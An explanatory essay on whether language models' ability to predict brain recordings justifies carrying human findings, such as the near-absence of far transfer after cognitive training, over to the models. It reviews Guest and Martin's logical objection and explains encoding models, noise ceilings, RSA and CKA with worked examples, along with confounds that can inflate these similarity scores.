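# Does similarity between brains and language models justify applying findings about human cognition to the models?

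## The argument from brain similarity and what would have to be shared

Neuroscientists who study perception and language often use artificial neural networks as models of the brain. They present the same words, sounds or pictures to a person and a network, record the activity inside each, and measure how well the network's activity predicts the person's. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, call this approach "neuroconnectionism" and note that its networks have attracted praise as the best current models of information processing in the brain and criticism for what they fail to explain.

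The work has also encouraged an inference in the opposite direction. If a language model resembles the human brain, then perhaps psychologists' findings about how people learn, what they forget, and how far a lesson in one subject helps with another also apply to the model. The inference would be valuable if it worked, because psychologists have run experiments on people for a century, while researchers have to study each new model from scratch.

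An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which adds up its inputs and applies a fixed function to the sum. A language model is a network trained on large amounts of text, mostly by predicting the next word. When a sentence passes through the network, every layer computes a list of numbers for it, called the layer's activation. Brain recordings also yield lists of numbers. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow, which rises a few seconds after the neurons in a region become active. It covers the whole brain but blurs together words heard in quick succession. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes surgically placed on the surface of the cortex, generally in patients awaiting epilepsy surgery. It follows activity within milliseconds, but only at a limited number of sites. A representation, in a brain or a network, is a pattern of activity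 that carries information about the input.

"The model predicts the brain" has a specific meaning here. Suppose a volunteer reads 500 sentences in a scanner. The researcher runs the same sentences through the model, takes one layer's activation a(x) for each sentence x, and fits a linear regression that estimates the response at one spot in the brain as a weighted sum of those numbers:

ŷ(x) = w · a(x) + b

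The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b on, say, 400 of the sentences and then predicts the responses to the other 100. This regression is called an encoding model, and its neural predictivity, or brain score, is the agreement between the predicted and recorded responses to the 100 held-out sentences. The weights w are part of the regression, not of the brain or the network.

Two terms from the study of learning complete the vocabulary. Generalization is a learner's performance on cases that its training did not include. Transfer is the effect of learning one task on performance at another. The inference from brain to model then takes three lines:

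1. The model's activations predict the brain's responses.
2. People show finding X.
3. So the model shows finding X.

### A human finding to carry across

Almost any result from psychology could stand in for X, but a useful test case is the finding that practicing one skill seldom improves skills that have little to do with it. It concerns learning itself, and psychologists have measured it many times. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) defines near transfer as the generalization of skills across similar domains, and far transfer as generalization across domains with little or no relation to each other. Analytic geometry should help a student learn calculus because the two overlap, but there is no clear reason why Latin sentence structure would.

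The study was a second-order meta-analysis, which pools the results of other meta-analyses instead of single experiments. It covered 332 samples and 21,968 participants. Four of the ten meta-analyses were on working-memory training, in which people practise holding and updating information in mind, with one each for typically developing children, children with learning disabilities, adults and older adults. The other six were on action video games, other video games, video games for older adults, music lessons, chess lessons, and games that involve physical exercise. The effect measure was Hedges' g, which is how much more the trained group improved than the control group, divided by the spread of scores before training. A g of 0.30 means the trained group gained three tenths of a standard deviation more than the control group.

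Raw averages of such studies are too high for two reasons. First, small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished. To correct for this, Sala and colleagues regressed the effect sizes on their standard errors and used the intercept, which estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. Second, people tend to do better when they believe they are receiving a treatment. To remove this placebo effect, the team repeated the analysis using only studies whose control group also did a demanding activity.

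| Average effect (Hedges' g) | Near transfer (working-memory training to other memory tasks) | Far transfer (all ten meta-analyses) |
|---|---|---|
| All studies, no correction | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Only studies with active control groups | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.19 | 0.00 |

After correction, near transfer is smaller but still present, while far transfer disappears. The far-transfer results of the ten meta-analyses differed no more than sampling error would produce, so neither the kind of training nor the age of the trainees made a detectable difference. When the regression gave no evidence of a positive effect, the team generally used the corrected estimate closest to zero. This choice favoured a result near zero, but it cannot have mattered much, since the uncorrected average against active controls was already 0.04.

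Sala and colleagues call the lack of far transfer "an invariant in human cognition", which goes further than their data. They measured effects immediately after training programmes that typically lasted weeks or months, and they acknowledge that years of schooling have a modest but fairly consistent effect on general cognitive ability. Gobet and Sala later reached the same conclusion in a review, *Cognitive Training*. However, *Toward a Science of Effective Cognitive Training* treats near transfer as uncontested and far transfer as "still hotly debated". *Near and far transfer: Is music special?* reanalyses a later meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet on music lessons. The critics objected that the original had dropped near-transfer results for the music groups but kept them for the active controls, and their reanalysis found a significant effect. Evidence on lasting effects is thinner. *Cognitive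 transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults*, which concerns people with mild cognitive impairment, puts sustained far transfer at g = 0.02, based on five trials with 397 participants. The confidence interval, from −0.26 to 0.29, is compatible with no effect or a small one in either direction.

The defensible claim about people is only that a few weeks or months of practice at one skill seldom detectably improves distant skills. If this were also true of language models, further training on chess problems would leave a model's legal drafting about the same. Whether it is true matters to anyone who trains models, because it bears on whether narrow training can create or damage distant abilities.

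### Four things that a brain and a model might share

Line 3 does not follow from lines 1 and 2 without a linking premise, that whatever the model's predictions show it shares with the brain also produces X in people. For this premise to hold, the model's success in predicting brain activity must be evidence that the two share some particular property, and that property must produce X in people. Whether either condition is plausible depends on the property, and there are at least four candidates.

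The least demanding thing a brain and a model could share is information about the input. Brain activity and model activations may both reflect that "dog" is a noun, that it refers to an animal, or that it was unexpected after the words before it. If an encoding model predicts brain responses to new sentences, the activations must contain something that varies with those responses. Findings about which distinctions are available in the human brain could then apply to the model. For example, if a brain area separates animals from tools, it is reasonable to look for the same distinction in a model that predicts that area well. Availability is still a weak property, because information can be present without being used. A recording of speech contains everything that a listener will extract from it, and a network's activations can hold information that never affects its output.

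Brain and model might also have the same geometry of representations, treating the same pairs of inputs as alike or different. Two systems can hold identical information in different arrangements. One might place "cat" near "dog", while the other places it near "cap" and needs a more complicated calculation to recover the meaning. If the geometry is shared, findings about how people judge similarity, which things they confuse, and how they extend a new fact to similar cases could apply to the model. For example, people who learn that robins have caught a disease are more likely to expect it in sparrows than in penguins. A model with the same distances among birds could well do the same, provided that it also extends facts according to distance.

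A shared way of learning is a different sort of claim, because it concerns how a system changes. Write θ for everything adjustable in a system, the strengths of connections in a brain or the weights in a network, and write U(θ, D) for the state that the system reaches after learning from data D. Recordings and activations show how each system responds to inputs at its present θ. Transfer from skill A to skill B is a different quantity:

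transfer from A to B = performance on B at U(θ, D_A) − performance on B at θ

where D_A is the practice material for skill A. Nothing in the first kind of measurement fixes U. Two systems could respond alike to every sentence today and come apart after the next lesson, because one adjusts a few connections a great deal and the other adjusts all of them slightly. Findings about transfer, interference between old and new learning, the order of lessons and the amount of practice all depend on U, and so they need this kind of sharing.

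The last property that brains and models might share is division into specialized parts. The human brain has a language network, a set of mostly left-hemisphere areas that respond selectively to language, and some people with severe damage to it can still do arithmetic or play chess. If a model divided its work along similar lines, findings about selective impairment, where damage removes one ability and spares another, could apply to it, as could findings about which tasks interfere with each other.

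The finding on remote transfer would apply to a language model only if the model learned as people do or was divided into parts as the brain is. Sala and colleagues connect the finding to the common elements theory that the psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth proposed in 1901, on which transfer depends on how many features the source and target domains share, and they argue that skill acquisition relies on domain-specific perceptual and conceptual knowledge. This could be read as a claim about learning, that practice builds up material only the practised domain can use, or as a claim about parts, that practice alters the machinery a task engages and leaves the rest alone. On either reading, knowing that a model and a brain represent "dog" similarly does not settle whether the finding applies to the model. Which tasks count as remote also depends on the learner. Chess and legal drafting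 have little in common for a person, but a network that handles both as text might use much of the same machinery for each. The two tasks would then be close for the network, even if the common elements theory were true of every learner.

Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in their review, *Linguistics and human brain*. They hold that successful prediction of brain activity is best read as evidence that language models capture dimensions of representation relevant to human language processing, and that stronger claims about mechanism need further behavioural, temporal, causal and biological evidence. In the terms used here, they accept neural predictivity as support for shared information and perhaps shared geometry, neither of which is enough to justify applying a finding about human cognition to the models.

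### Guest and Martin's objection

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that high neural predictivity does not establish that a model works as the brain does, even though a model that did would be expected to predict the brain well. They translated claims from published work into formal logic. Let P be "the model correlates with human behavioural or brain data" and Q be "the model does what humans do". Many passages in the literature then read as an argument of the form: if P then Q; P; therefore Q. The form is valid, but nobody has grounds for its first premise. Scientists do have grounds for the converse, if Q then P, but Q does not follow from that conditional and P. Inferring Q anyway is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. For example, rain wets the street, but a wet street does not prove that it rained, because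 street cleaners may have wet it.

Guest and Martin add a test of whether researchers really believe "if P then Q". Anyone who does must also accept that a model which fails to do what humans do cannot correlate with human data. Image-recognition networks fail in ways that no person would. For example, a change to a photograph too slight for people to notice can make a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Researchers respond that the network needs different training or a better design, or that the error is more human than it looks. They do not conclude that the network never matched human data. Researchers therefore apply the conditional when a model succeeds but not when it fails, and Guest and Martin take this as a sign that it was never a sound description of how models relate to brains.

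The argument is unsound because very different mechanisms can produce the same function, a principle called multiple realizability. Guest and Martin illustrate this with two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and keep the same time, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Opening the digital clock will teach you nothing about the gears in the other. They then give an example of a faulty argument by analogy between the two kinds of clock: digital clocks display the time; clockwork clocks display the time and need winding; therefore digital clocks need winding. The three-line argument has the same structure, with agreement in brain responses in place of displaying the time and poor far transfer in place of needing winding.

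Guest and Martin use the philosopher John Norton's account of what makes some arguments by analogy good. If you know the melting point of one sample of a chemical element, you know it for all samples, because an element is uniform, but the melting point of one lump of wax is a poor guide to that of the next, because "wax" covers many mixtures. The two inferences have the same form, but only the first is justified by a fact about the material. The linking premise would have to be a fact of this kind about brains and language models. Guest and Martin list comparisons between monkey and human vision as another example of the invalid form. They are right as a matter of logic, but a biologist who argues from monkeys to people can at least appeal to common ancestry. A language model shares no ancestor with people. It is trained on text they wrote, but similar input is much weaker grounds for conclusions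 about how a system learns.

Guest and Martin object to inferring that the brain must work in a certain way because a network that works that way predicts it. The argument for applying human findings to language models goes in the other direction, from brain to network. Both inferences depend on the claim that the brain and the network share a mechanism, so the objection applies to both.

This objection weakens as Q becomes more modest, though, and "does what humans do" is a sweeping Q. If Q is only that the model's activations carry some information that also drives the brain's response, then good prediction on new sentences comes close to establishing it. The remaining risk is that the activations and the brain's response both track some third thing. Guest and Martin cite a cautionary analysis in which the activity of neurons in mice correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency. If Q is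 that the model and the brain learn in the same way, the gap between P and Q is as wide as Guest and Martin say.

### The probabilistic reply

A defender of the inference can answer that it is meant to be probabilistic. Affirming the consequent is a fallacy in deductive logic, but it is a normal way of learning from evidence when the aim is only to make a hypothesis more probable. Scientific evidence rarely entails the hypothesis it supports. A positive test doesn't prove that a patient is ill, but it is evidence of illness because ill people test positive more often than healthy people do. Similarly, good neural predictivity supports a shared mechanism to the extent that models with that mechanism would predict brain responses better, or more often, than models without it.

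Guest and Martin concede part of this. They say that they do not recommend deductive rules for inductive problems, and that they use logic to show how the published arguments read. They also approve of more careful wording, such as one modelling group's remark that a close match between model and human performance "suggests" that the model "may provide a good analog". The word "may" makes the argument probabilistic. However, they doubt that hedging in ordinary prose protects readers from the fallacy, and they maintain that a probabilistic argument still needs a true premise connecting correlation with mechanism in the right direction. They also have reservations about inference to the best explanation, in which one accepts whichever hypothesis best accounts for the evidence. This works only with a selection of good explanations, which they suspect the field does not yet have.

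The disagreement is partly over what a network is supposed to be. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, regard neural networks as a medium in which scientists can express many different hypotheses about computation. On that view, scientists can reasonably keep working with networks after one of them misclassifies a panda, because the error refutes only one hypothesis. But the view also makes it harder to apply human findings to models. If each network expresses its own hypothesis, a high brain score for one network supports a claim about that network only, and a model with a different design or training history needs its own evidence.

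The strength of the probabilistic reply therefore depends on how often a network that learns differently from the brain, or divides its work differently, would predict the brain's responses just as well. Neither side gives an estimate of this. We already know that clocks with gears and clocks with microchips both keep good time, but for language models we need experiments, starting with ones that establish what a brain score measures and how high a network without the brain's mechanism can score.

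## Measuring how similar a brain and a model are

Researchers have two main ways to measure how similar a brain and a language model are. They can fit an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain responses from the language model's activations, or use representational similarity analysis (RSA), which checks whether the brain and the language model represent the same pairs of stimuli as similar. Each method gives a single score, but the scores measure different things, so the same brain and language model can score well on one and badly on the other.

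### Encoding models

In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 image and video networks with fMRI recordings from ten people who watched three-second video clips. Their study concerns vision, but researchers compare brains with language models in the same way, using sentences instead of video clips.

The volunteers watched 1,000 training clips three times each and 102 test clips ten times each. The researchers averaged the responses to each clip because a voxel, the small block of tissue that forms one point of an fMRI image, never responds to the same clip in exactly the same way twice. They then ran the clips through each network, extracted the activations of up to 15 layers, and compressed each layer's activations to 5,919 numbers per clip. For each brain region, they chose the network's best layer using only the training clips, because a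 layer chosen on the test clips might have scored highest there by chance.

With 5,919 weights to fit and only 1,000 training clips, an ordinary regression can reproduce the training responses perfectly, noise included, and then fail on new clips. Ridge regression reduces this problem by penalizing large weights. For each voxel it finds the w and b that minimize

Σ (y(x) − w · a(x) − b)² + λ‖w‖²

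where the sum runs over the training stimuli, y(x) is the recorded response to stimulus x, a(x) is the layer's activation, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. At λ = 0 this is ordinary regression. As λ grows, the weights shrink toward zero, until the regression predicts the average response for every stimulus. Höfling and colleagues tried 19 values of λ between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁹ and kept the one that best predicted training clips they had left out of the fit.

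The usual score is the correlation r between the predicted and recorded responses to the test stimuli. Höfling and colleagues instead reported R², the share of the variance in the recordings that the predictions account for, which is never higher than r². Either score is meaningful only if the test stimuli are independent of the training stimuli, which is easy to get wrong with language data.

### The noise ceiling

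Even a perfect model could not reach r = 1, because part of every recording is noise. Suppose that a recorded response is the sum of a signal s, which the stimulus evokes every time, and noise n, which changes from one presentation to the next. A model that knew s exactly would correlate with the recording at

r_max = √( var(s) / (var(s) + var(n)) )

This value is the noise ceiling. If 9% of the variance in a voxel's recordings is signal, the ceiling is √0.09 = 0.30.

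Researchers usually divide a model's score by the noise ceiling, and the result depends on whether they square the correlations first. If a model reaches r = 0.24 under a ceiling of 0.30, dividing one correlation by the other gives 80%. Squaring both first, to compare variances, gives 0.0576 / 0.09 = 64%. Without dividing by the ceiling, the model accounts for 5.8% of the variance in the recordings. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "80% of the noise ceiling" could easily conclude that the model captures most of the voxel's activity.

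The ceiling is also an estimate, and errors in it carry over to the score. If the true ceiling were 0.40, the same model would reach 60% of it, and if it were 0.25, the model would reach 96%. Researchers can estimate the ceiling by comparing responses to repeated presentations of the same stimulus, or by testing how well other people's brain responses predict this person's. Höfling and colleagues made two estimates of the second kind. They predicted one person's responses from those of one other person for the lower estimate, and from the average of the other nine people for the upper one, which was substantially higher because the average contains less noise.

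When Höfling and colleagues used regression, the best networks matched or beat the lower estimate in almost every region. A network can do this without resembling the brain more closely than a second brain does, because another person's brain scan is a noisy predictor, while a network's activations are the same every time. The team also questioned whether the differences that normalization brings out among models mean much when the models leave so much variance unexplained, since there are many ways of being poorly aligned with the brain and only a few ways of being strongly aligned. Two models that each account for 6% of the variance may account for different parts of it.

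Encoding models are useful because they make testable predictions about particular places in the brain and about stimuli that were not used to fit them. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, prefer such mappings because, in their view, a good model of the brain's mechanism should accurately predict neural activity in typical subjects. However, the regression can give a large weight to any part of the activation that happens to be useful and ignore the rest. A layer can therefore score well even if only a small fraction of its activity relates to something the brain also tracks.

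### Representational similarity analysis

RSA avoids regression by comparing relations between stimuli. The idea is older than brain imaging. In 1970 the psychologists Shepard and Chipman compared people's judgments of how similar objects were with how many features the objects shared (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023, *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*). Neuroscientists apply the idea to patterns of activity. For each pair of stimuli, they compute a dissimilarity, often one minus the correlation between the patterns the two stimuli produce, and enter it in a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix. They make one table for the brain and one for the model, and the RSA score is the correlation between the two tables.

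Here is an invented example with four sentences:

- A: "the dog bit the man"
- B: "the man bit the dog"
- C: "the hound nipped the man"
- D: "the bank raised rates"

Suppose a brain region is sensitive to who did what to whom, while a model is barely sensitive to word order. Sentences A and C describe almost the same event in different words, so the brain region treats them as close. Sentences A and B contain the same words in a different order, so the model treats them as almost identical.

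| Pair | Brain dissimilarity | Brain rank | Model dissimilarity | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.20 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 |
| AB | 0.50 | 2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| BC | 0.60 | 3 | 0.35 | 3 |
| CD | 0.85 | 4 | 0.88 | 4 |
| AD | 0.90 | 5 | 0.90 | 5 |
| BD | 0.95 | 6 | 0.92 | 6 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. Only AC and AB differ, by one rank each, so the score is 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. The score is close to the maximum of 1 even though the model and the brain differ on which sentence is closest in meaning to "the dog bit the man".

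The score is high because of sentence D, which is unrelated to the others. D is far from the other sentences in both systems, so the three pairs that include it take the top three ranks in both columns. A model could reverse the order within those three pairs, and within the other three, and still score 0.54. Without D, three pairs remain and the score falls to 1 − 12/24 = 0.50. An ordinary correlation on the raw dissimilarities, the measure Höfling and colleagues used, falls further, from 0.84 to −0.12. Three pairs are far too few for a real study, but larger sets of stimuli have the same problem if most of their variation comes from a few obvious contrasts.

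RSA's main advantage is that researchers do not need to know which unit in the model corresponds to which voxel. According to the review *Representational geometry*, establishing this correspondence can be difficult and generally requires separate experimental data. Because RSA skips this step, it can compare fMRI with recordings from single neurons, a monkey with a person, or either one with a network. It also has no weights to fit, so a model cannot score well just because a regression has picked out a small part of its activity. This can also be a drawback, because if a brain region uses only some of a layer's features, the others will lower the score.

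### Centered kernel alignment

A third measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is closely related to RSA. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Let X be a table of brain responses, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each voxel, and let Y be the same table for a model, with a column for each unit. After subtracting the average from every column, compute

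CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

XXᵀ is a table of how similar the brain's responses are for each pair of stimuli, and YYᵀ is the equivalent table for the model. The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and the denominator adjusts for the overall size of the entries in each table. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Like RSA, CKA doesn't require matching units or fitting. Rotating a system's activity or multiplying all of it by one number doesn't change the score, but stretching it along only some directions does. CKA is therefore stricter than regression, which can undo the stretching. It is also convenient for following a single network as it learns. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), a study of how networks lose old skills when they learn new ones, uses CKA to measure the similarity between hidden representations.

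### Confounds that produce high RSA scores

In the four-sentence example, D differs from the other sentences in topic, vocabulary and meaning, so a system sensitive to any of these will place it far from them. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) shows how severe this kind of confound can be.

They trained a standard image-classification network on photographs from ten categories, such as dogs and ships. They then trained a second network with the same design on copies of the photographs in which the position of a single altered pixel gave away the category. They put the pixels for two categories close together if the first network represented those categories as similar. The second network learned to rely entirely on the pixel. It classified every altered image correctly but did no better than chance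 on the originals. Yet on the altered images, its RSA score with the first network was about as high as the score between two networks trained on the originals. The scores were much lower when the team placed the pixels without regard to the first network's geometry, or in the opposite arrangement.

Dujmović and colleagues then repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region involved in recognizing objects. They positioned a small patch on each image according to the monkeys' representational geometry. Networks that relied on the patch alone matched the monkeys' geometry as closely as networks that had first trained on a large set of natural photographs and then on the unaltered images. The networks that relied on the patch scored low on images without it.

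The team calls the high score between unlike systems a "mimic effect" and the score's dependence on the choice of stimuli a "modulation effect". They illustrate the modulation effect with two simple mathematical systems, one that represents objects by their distance from each other and one that uses the angle between them. The two systems had very similar geometries on a set of birds and bicycles, where distances and angles happened to be correlated, but not on a set of dogs and airplanes from the same population.

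Researchers don't hide informative pixels in the images they use in real experiments, but Dujmović and colleagues reply that natural categories could produce the same problem because they come in hierarchies. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, color and texture, and differ from airplanes and ships in all three, so a system that uses texture and a system that uses shape could arrive at similar geometries without anyone arranging it. This makes accidental mimicry plausible, but it does not show how common it is. In a later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to use RSA to infer alignment between networks and brains will have to manipulate the images to remove such confounds.

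### High scores without the relevant information

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores between Models and Brains*, tested the measures on random numbers instead of a model. They gradually adjusted the numbers to raise their similarity score with electrode recordings from monkeys, and checked as they went how much information about the task the numbers contained. In one experiment, monkeys watched colored moving dots and had to attend to either the color or the motion. A decoder trained on the recordings can identify which of the two the monkey was attending to. If a high similarity score guaranteed that a dataset shared the important content of the recordings, a decoder trained on the optimized numbers should do equally well.

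A score near 1 did not always mean that the numbers contained as much task information as the monkeys' recordings. In one dataset, CKA and ordinary regression scores came close to 1, but the decoder still did worse on the numbers than on the recordings. Ridge regression with cross-validation had the same problem at some settings of λ. The score at which the numbers contained most of the task information also varied. For one set of recordings, it ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. For a single measure, it was about 0.5 in one dataset and above 0.8 in another. A fixed threshold for a "brain-like" score therefore makes little sense.

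The mathematics explains why CKA is so forgiving. Any set of recordings varies a lot in some directions and little in others. Statisticians call these directions principal components and write λᵢ for the variance along each. (This λ has nothing to do with the ridge penalty.) Cloos and colleagues worked out what happens to CKA when random noise replaces one component, k, and everything else stays the same:

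CKA ≈ Σ_{i≠k} λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Because CKA's formula squares the variances, small components barely affect the score. If activity has just two components, with variances of 9 and 1, and noise replaces the smaller one, CKA is still about 81/82, or 0.99. If the larger component reflects a sentence's topic and the smaller one reflects who bit whom, a model could lose the distinction between biter and victim with almost no change in its score.

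Cloos and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on tasks and compared them with two sets of monkey recordings. Which networks were most similar to the brain depended on the measure, and so did whether most of them beat simple baselines. A philosophical paper, *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024), makes a related argument about RSA. It holds that different similarity measures match the brain and the network through different mechanisms, and that there is no way to decide which of these is relevant to recognizing objects.

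The optimized numbers are an extreme case. Language models aren't trained to match monkey recordings, and a model that solves a task must contain some information about it. The experiment therefore shows that a high score doesn't guarantee a model has the relevant information, but not that high-scoring models usually lack it. Researchers can check directly by decoding the variable they care about from both the model and the brain.

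### The same function with different representations

Similarity scores can also be low when two networks compute the same thing. Suppose a network returns its two input numbers unchanged, and its one hidden layer copies them. A second network multiplies the first number by ten on the way into its hidden layer and divides it by ten on the way out. The two networks give the same output for every input, but the distances between inputs in their hidden layers differ. In the first network, the input (0, 0) is 1 away from (1, 0) and 3 away from (0, 3). In the second, those distances are 10 and 3, so (0, 0) is closer to (0, 3) instead. An encoding model could predict one hidden layer from the other almost perfectly, because regression can undo the multiplication, but RSA compares distances, so it would give a lower score.

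Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived the general form of this freedom for linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. A network with one hidden layer has two such matrices, W¹ and W², and computes W²W¹x from an input x. In their setting the solution has the form

W¹ = Q√A Vᵀ and W² = U√A Q⁻¹

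where U, A and V describe the associations between inputs and outputs that the network has learned so far. Q can be any invertible matrix, since Q⁻¹ cancels it in the product W²W¹, and the network's behavior does not depend on it. The hidden layer does depend on Q. If Q only rotates the activity, all distances stay the same, but if it stretches the activity, the distances change. Saxe and colleagues found that Q is close to a rotation when training starts from small random weights. In this case the task largely determines which inputs the network treats as similar.

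Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, extended the analysis to every optimal solution of a network of this kind with one hidden layer. They divided the solutions into task-specific and task-agnostic ones. In task-specific solutions, the training data fully determine the similarities between hidden representations. In task-agnostic solutions, the network carries extra information that doesn't affect its output, and the similarities can be almost anything. For example, they built a network that correctly placed items in a hierarchy while its hidden representations of those items formed the outline of an elephant. They also took a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits and rearranged its hidden responses to 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing the class it predicted for any training image.

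Neither standard measure reliably showed whether two of the linear networks computed the same function. When Braun and colleagues used regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's, the score depended mainly on whether the solutions were task-specific or task-agnostic, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function. RSA scores varied unpredictably whenever one of the networks was task-agnostic. They reliably reflected function only when the networks' constraints fixed their similarity structure.

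Two networks can have identical hidden layers and still compute different functions, because the weights after the hidden layer differ. A language model's layer could therefore match a brain area exactly while the model and the brain use them for different purposes.

These proofs concern small networks and establish what is possible, not what training actually produces. Braun and colleagues found that resistance to noise in the weights pushes a network toward a task-specific solution, while good performance on new data and resistance to noise in the input do not. Connections between neurons fluctuate in strength, and common training methods for artificial networks favor small weights, which has an effect similar to that of weight noise. Brains and networks may therefore both tend toward task-specific solutions. If they do, a high RSA score is stronger evidence of a shared task than it would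 be for arbitrary networks. However, Braun and colleagues describe this tendency as a bias rather than a general principle, and warn against assuming without specific justification that similar representations go with similar functions.

### Using other brains as the yardstick

Since no score is good in itself, some researchers now ask whether a model resembles a person's brain as closely as another person's brain does. They still have to decide what kind of mapping to allow in the comparison. Thobani and colleagues propose using whatever mapping works between real brains. They define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between individuals as accurately as possible. The class should be flexible enough to match the same brain area across individuals, which pairing neurons one to one fails to do even between two people. It should also be strict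 enough to tell different areas apart.

Thobani and colleagues looked for such a class in three populations. The first was a set of copies of one image network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. The copies had learned nearly the same thing, but linear regression predicted one copy's responses from another's only moderately well. This was because each unit applies a fixed function to its summed input, and the copies' responses were almost linearly related before this function but not after it. A mapping that reversed the function, applied a linear regression and then reapplied the function was more accurate and distinguished the layers better. In recordings from 31 mice, an approximate version of this mapping also predicted responses better than plain regression. In human fMRI data it brought no noticeable improvement, perhaps because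 fMRI is too coarse, and ridge regression was the best candidate.

The most useful result for comparing models is that the mapping should run in both directions. Researchers normally predict the brain from the model, which shows whether the model lacks something the brain region has, but not whether it contains many things the region lacks. When Thobani and colleagues also predicted the model from the brain, they could distinguish networks that had scored about the same in the usual direction. For example, networks whose units are arranged spatially like the visual cortex did better in the reverse direction, in line with earlier evidence. The team acknowledges that recording only a sample of neurons may affect the reverse direction. They also tested only a handful of mappings, so the true class of mappings could be different.

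Höfling and colleagues instead use the relations between brain regions. The primary visual cortex, V1, processes simple features such as edges, and later regions process more complex ones. A good model of V1 should therefore predict V1 well and later regions less well. A model that predicts every region equally well may be a useful predictive tool, but it does not behave like V1. To build a test from this idea, the team measured how similar one person's activity in a region was to the activity in every visual region of another person. Each region had a distinctive profile of similarities that was stable across people. As an independent check, the team compared these profiles with the physical connections between regions, averaged over 1,065 people. In six regions, including V1, the profiles and connections were more similar than expected by chance.

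The team then computed the same profile for each network, mainly with RSA, because the regression scores had already reached the level of agreement between individual brains. Networks with nearly tied scores for a single region had very different profiles, and none matched the brain profiles as well as brains matched each other. V-JEPA 2, a family of video models, had the highest overall scores on both RSA and regression, but its profiles matched poorly in most regions. Requiring both a good score and a good profile match eliminated most candidates in most regions. Höfling and colleagues conclude that the usual scores may be enough to find models that predict brain activity, but that claims about shared computation may need stronger evidence.

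Neither team tested language models, and a measure developed for vision may not transfer directly to them. The language network has no processing hierarchy as well established as the visual one that starts at V1, so it is less clear what profile a language model should reproduce.

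## Checking a language result against simpler explanations

Much of the case that language models resemble the human brain goes back to *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021). The study compared 43 models with brain recordings and reported that the best predicted responses to sentences about as well as the noise in the recordings allowed. In April 2026, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues published a reanalysis of the same recordings, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. Most of the 2021 findings either disappeared or turned out to have a much simpler explanation.

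### The 2021 result

The simplest of the 43 models, such as GloVe, are static word embeddings, which assign each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. The others are contextual, so their activation for "bank" depends on the words around it. Some of these are recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. Most are transformers, the design behind today's language models, in which each word's activation draws directly on other words in the text. A unidirectional transformer such as GPT-2 uses only the preceding words, because it is trained to predict the next one. A bidirectional transformer such as BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides.

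The recordings came from three earlier experiments. People read short passages in Pereira2018, read isolated sentences in Fedorenko2016 and listened to stories in Blank2014.

| | Passages (Pereira2018) | Sentences (Fedorenko2016) | Stories (Blank2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | fMRI | ECoG | fMRI |
| Participants | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Material | 168 passages, 627 sentences | 52 sentences of 8 words | 8 stories |
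| One response per | sentence | word | 2 seconds |
| Recording sites | 13,553 voxels | 97 electrodes | 60 brain regions |
| Noise ceiling (correlation) | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| GPT-2 XL's score in 2021 | close to 100% of ceiling | close to 100% of ceiling | 32% of ceiling |

All the recording sites were in the language network, which Schrimpf and colleagues identified in each person by finding the areas that responded more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. The best model overall was GPT-2 XL, a unidirectional transformer with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights. Earlier models had typically accounted for at most 30 to 50% of the predictable signal. However, the ceilings are low, so a model that reaches a ceiling of 0.32 accounts for about 10% of the variance in the recordings, and one that reaches 0.17 accounts for about 3%. On the stories, a score of 32% of the ceiling corresponds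 to a correlation of about 0.06.

Schrimpf and colleagues based their broader conclusions on patterns across the models. Models that scored well on one dataset tended to score well on the others, with correlations of 0.50 between passages and sentences and 0.63 between passages and stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores (r = 0.44), and no other language task they tried showed this relationship. Untrained models, whose weights are still random, scored well above chance, and their scores correlated with those of the trained versions. The team concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language, and that a model's architecture contributes substantially to its match with the brain.

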